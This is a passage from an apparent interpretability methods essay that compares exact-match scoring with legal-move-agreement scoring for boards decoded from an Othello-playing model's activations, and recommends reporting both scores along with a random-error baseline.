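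Testing longer continuations can reveal mistakes that testing only the next move misses. In the example with C2 misread, all six single moves remain legal on the decoded board, but only 26 of the 28 two-move continuations do. The chance of remaining legal isn't constant here, so the formula is only a guide. Counting only the continuations that remain legal also misses the six illegal ones that the decoded board allows. Dividing the 26 shared continuations by the 34 that are legal on at least one of the boards accounts for both kinds of mistake and gives 76%.

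The case for exact match is that the state of a game includes more than its legal moves. For this reason, Walker and Lyons score exact states rather than checking whether the predicted and true positions allow the same continuations. The two measures differ most at the end of an Othello game. Once the board is full, neither player has a legal move, so a decoded board with every owner wrong would match the true one on legal moves while showing the wrong winner.

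I think exact match is the right standard for the claim that someone can recover the state of the game from the activations. Matching the legal moves is enough for the narrower claim that the model has what it needs to choose a legal move. Neither score shows that the model uses the board, so a claim about use also needs edits or the contested-move test.

Studies should report how often the decoded board is exactly right and how often it gives the right legal moves. As a baseline for the second score, they should also report how often randomly misread discs would leave the legal moves unchanged. If 70% of decoded boards are exactly right and 90% give the right legal moves, then two-thirds of the wrong boards contain only errors that don't change the legal moves. That would be a sign that the model represents the squares that affect legal moves more accurately than the others only if random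 errors left the legal moves unchanged much less often.
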